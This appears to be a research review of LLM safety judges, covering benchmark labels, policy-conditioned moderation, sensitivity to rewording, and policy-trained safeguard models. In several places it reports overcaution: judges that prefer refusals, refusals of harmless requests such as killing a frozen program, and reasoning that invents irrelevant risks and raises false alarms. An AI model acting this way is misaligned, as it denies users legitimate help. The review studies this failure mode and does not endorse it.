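A judge of safety has to distinguish correct refusals, such as refusing to help someone hurt a neighbour, from refusals that fail the user, such as refusing a harmless request for an essay. If this mostly means applying a rule, long reasoning should help most when the judge has that rule in writing. If it depends mostly on values, reasoning should help little, with or without a written rule.

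### Where the labels come from

In some safety tests, the judge must choose between a refusal and a reply that complies. The correct choice usually depends on the type of request, so it can vary within the same benchmark. A refusal is the better reply when a user asks how to poison a relative, but the worse one when a user asks how to kill a frozen program, which is harmless despite the violent verb. Without harmless requests like this, a judge that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score.

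RewardBench and RM-Bench include both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues set one refusal against three compliant replies in each safety item, so an evaluator that always prefers refusals should do very well there. Most recent models refuse these requests, so to find enough compliant replies they added models with weak safety training, some of them very small, and used special prompts to make other models comply. An evaluator may be able to spot some of the compliant replies by their poor writing.

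In other tests, the model judges whether a single reply, or an AI agent's record of actions, is harmful. People often supply the reference labels, which depend on their standards. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) uses ASSEBench, which has a strict and a lenient human label for each of 1,476 agent records. The two labels differ on about a tenth of the records.

A label assigned under a written policy depends on both the policy and the text. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a collection of 50,000 online posts in which changing the policy changed the labels of 10,000.

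### Scores on the general benchmarks

The table gives accuracy on the safety items of the three benchmarks. Its results come from Malik and colleagues, RM-R1 (Chen and colleagues) and ReasonGRM (Chen and colleagues).

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 81.6 | – | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ordinary | 82.8 | – | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 86.6 | – | 91.7 |
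| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary | 86.8 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 88.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | – | 88.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Optional thinking | – | 90.9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Optional thinking | – | 89.5 | – |
| RM-R1 (from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | Trained judge | 91.9 | – | 93.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 90.8 | 93.3 | 95.7 |

QwQ-32B scores 1.7 points higher than the ordinary model of the same size on RewardBench's safety items. The gap is about 13 of 740 items, which chance could easily explain. Training QwQ-32B by rewarding verdicts that matched preference labels, without giving it any reasoning to imitate, raised its score by another 2.9 points.

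The other two benchmarks don't include a matched pair of off-the-shelf models. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores below the smaller Flash and the Skywork reward model. On RM-Bench, all the reasoning judges in the comparison were trained to judge. The earlier test of Qwen3 models on RewardBench is still the better evidence, and there turning on thinking never added more than 3.5 points on safety.

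Providers' filters may also distort the RewardBench 2 scores. The judge's prompt contains the user's request and often the compliant replies, and a filter may block the whole prompt before the judge can give a verdict. Malik and colleagues warn that this may have happened to some safety items, but they don't say how many. If a filter blocked 5% of the items and they counted as wrong, a judge that was right on 95% of the rest would score about 90%, a loss as large as most of the gaps in the table. Reward models that researchers run on their own computers have an unfair advantage because no provider filters their prompts.

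### One request under two policies

*Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes two policies for a judge that moderates a platform. Under the permissive policy, the judge should remove content only if it explicitly dehumanises people because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, and should allow content that is merely rude or vulgar. Under the restrictive policy, the judge should remove anything that could be considered offensive or disrespectful to any person or group and, when in doubt, remove the content.

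Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a chant about a rival football team's fans, and the chatbot writes one that calls them "a herd of brainless animals". The judge has to decide whether the user may post the chant.

The permissive policy prohibits content only if it dehumanises people and targets a protected characteristic. The chant is dehumanising because it compares people to animals, but supporting a football team is not a protected characteristic, so the judge should allow it. A judge that reacted only to the word "animals" would wrongly reject it.

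Under the restrictive policy, the judge should remove the chant because it plainly disrespects a group. A quick reading leads to the same verdict as a long one, so reasoning doesn't always add much, even when the judge has a written policy to apply.

Without a policy, the judge can recognize that the chant is insulting and that football fans often trade insults, but it can't determine from this which insults the platform allows. Reasoning has limits even with a policy. If the chant mocked the fans' home town, and most people there shared a religion, the judge would have to decide whether the insult was about religion, which the permissive policy doesn't resolve.

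### Taking the policy away

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested how much judges rely on the policy. They ran Qwen3-4B with and without thinking on two sets of cases that come with written rules. Each DynaBench case has 13.8 rules on average, most of which don't apply to it. They shuffled the rules and added versions of some cases with the broken rule removed, so that the correct verdict became "safe". F1 means the same here as on DeltaBench, but for broken rules instead of faulty sections.

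| Qwen3-4B | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GuardSet-X, accuracy | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| GuardSet-X, F1 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| DynaBench, accuracy | 63.1 | 65.0 |
| DynaBench, F1 | 26.9 | 55.1 |
| DynaBench with no rules supplied, F1 | below 6 | below 6 |

Thinking doubles the judge's F1 on DynaBench, but only when the judge is given the rules. Without them, it labels nearly everything safe, with or without thinking. The rule-following account predicts this, but any other result would have been surprising. Many rules in this kind of test are specific to one deployment, such as a requirement that a financial adviser include a disclaimer, and a judge can't work out such a rule by thinking. The result is weaker evidence about widely recognised harms.

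The small rise in accuracy on DynaBench hides a large change in behaviour. If *t* is the share of all cases that the judge correctly flags and *w* is the share it gets wrong, then

F1 = 2*t* / (2*t* + *w*)

Without thinking, 36.95% of judgments were wrong and F1 was 26.88%, so correctly flagged violations made up about 6.8% of all cases. With thinking, 34.99% of judgments were wrong and F1 was 55.12%, so that share rose to about 21.5%. For every 100 cases, thinking therefore led to about 15 more correctly flagged violations, but also about 13 more flags on cases that broke no rule.

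Li and colleagues also checked whether the judges had flagged violations for the right reason. When they removed only the broken rule, the verdict changed to "safe" in 64% of cases without thinking and 82% with it. These figures presumably cover only violations that the judge had flagged, because without thinking it flagged fewer than a third. The thinking judge was evidently better at basing its verdict on a particular rule.

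The two versions may not share the same weights, however, because Alibaba has also released a separately trained model called Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the name that Li and colleagues use in their results. On GuardSet-X, which also supplies its rules, thinking added less than two points of accuracy and took 39 times as long.

General ability also seems to matter more when a judge has to apply specific rules. On HarmBench, which covers familiar kinds of harm, Li and colleagues report an F1 of 82.3 for GPT-4o and 83.2 for the far smaller Qwen3-4B with thinking turned off. On PolicyGuardBench, where judges check the actions of web-browsing agents against a policy, GPT-4o scored 87.8, while Qwen3-4B scored 53.5.

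Giving a judge more policy text can also help. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested this in a system where several AI agents debate each case, and found that adding OpenAI's usage policies to a shorter safety policy raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on one test set by 4.7%.

### Changing the policy's strictness or wording

A judge that applies a rule should change its verdict when the rule's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. Weng and colleagues tested for both behaviors in four small, cheap judges: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used a strict policy, under which any violation counted, and a lenient one, under which only clear and significant violations counted.

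Moving from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of each judge's verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, so the policy clearly affected their verdicts. It is harder to say whether they changed the right number. The strict and lenient human labels differed on half of the ASSEBench records in the main sample. If the 200 records in this test had the same mix, about half of the verdicts should have changed, so some judges changed too few and others too many.

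Rewording the prompt also changed verdicts. Three annotators confirmed that each new version meant the same as the original, yet up to 9.1% more verdicts changed than when the researchers reran the same prompt. For three of the four judges, the most disruptive edit was moving the exceptions into their own section at the front. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, changed no more verdicts after rewording than on a repeated run. Even so, 31% of its changes were on clear cases after a rewording that should have made no difference.

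Li and colleagues' results suggest that thinking helps with this weakness. When they put the same rules in a different order, Qwen3-4B kept its verdict 79.6% of the time without thinking and 89.1% with it. Weng and colleagues didn't compare judges with and without thinking.

### Reasoning models trained on policies

If applying a written policy took only general reasoning, an off-the-shelf reasoning model should do it about as well as one trained for the task. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (October 2025) allows a direct comparison. The safeguard models are gpt-oss models trained further to label content under a supplied policy. Safety Reasoner is a similar model that OpenAI uses internally.

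In the hardest test, each text came with several policies, and a model scored only if it labeled the text correctly under every policy. The other two columns give F1 on a 2022 moderation dataset and on ToxicChat, a set of messages that users sent to a chatbot.

| Model | Policy training | All policies correct | 2022 set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
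| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Yes | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | No | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | Yes | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

Policy training raised the larger gpt-oss model's score on the test with several policies by 14 points, from 32.5% to 46.3%, whereas using the larger model instead of the smaller one added almost nothing. The scoring rule exaggerates the gain from training, however, because a text counts as correct only if the model is right on every policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five for each text and mistakes were independent, accuracy on each policy would have risen from about 80% to about 86%.

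The training may have taught the models to read a policy more closely, or taught them how OpenAI's labellers interpret vague wording. The second explanation would fit OpenAI's remark that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat a safeguard model that reasons from the policy. All six models in the table reason before they answer, so the test can't measure how much the reasoning contributes.

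### Why the gains are small

On RewardBench, QwQ-32B improved much less on safety than on mathematics and code, and high baselines explain little of the difference. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 86.8% on safety and 86.3% on mathematics and code, so QwQ-32B had about the same room to improve on both. It made 13% fewer mistakes on safety and 82% fewer on mathematics and code. High baselines matter more on RM-Bench, where GPT-4o already scores 91.7%.

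There is no gain from reasoning on RMB either, although it leaves more room for improvement. On its harmlessness pairs, the RM-R1 judge in the table above scored 80.9% and GPT-4o 81.4%. RM-R1 was trained to judge, though, so it isn't an off-the-shelf model. Malik and colleagues also point out that a language model determined RMB's preferences, which could favour GPT-4o.

Contested labels are a better explanation, but the labels aren't random. The Skywork reward model matches 95.7% of RM-Bench's safety labels, even though the right choice is sometimes to refuse and sometimes to answer, so the labels must be fairly consistent. They seem to reflect one particular standard for when to refuse, which a model can learn from examples but can't work out from the request alone.

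An experiment by Malik and colleagues supports this. They trained reward models from the same 8B base on two collections of preferences. The best model trained on one collection scored 81.1% on safety and the best trained on the other 88.0%, while their mathematics scores differed by less than two points. The earlier result that a written rubric helped Qwen3-4B more than thinking did on safety also fits, though some of those rubrics may have revealed the answer.

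People may still disagree about where to draw the line between safe and unsafe. Malik and colleagues left out requests they considered too contentious, including questions on subjective matters and requests that treat the model as human. A written policy doesn't settle every disagreement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. The two models usually chose the same label, but Qwen3.5 often labelled content safe that Gemma 4 labelled rude.

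Reasoning could also make safety judgments worse by introducing irrelevant risks. A judge might call a recipe dangerous after reasoning about the sharp knife it requires. Li and colleagues argue that free-form reasoning tends to draw on general safety habits, with little attention to the policy. OpenAI similarly warns that its safeguard models' chains of thought can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they are applying.

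The evidence that this affects verdicts is mixed. The thinking judge raised 13 extra false alarms per 100 DynaBench cases. It may have imagined risks, but it may also have misread the supplied rules. It did better when the broken rule was removed, which suggests that it wasn't ignoring the policy. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether the reasoning behind each false alarm relies on a supplied rule or on a danger that no rule mentions.

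Reasoning may make no difference in many safety cases. *AdaGuard* (2026) trained a policy judge to reason only when doing so was likely to improve its verdict. The judge matched the F1 of a version that always reasoned, although it reasoned on only about a third of cases.
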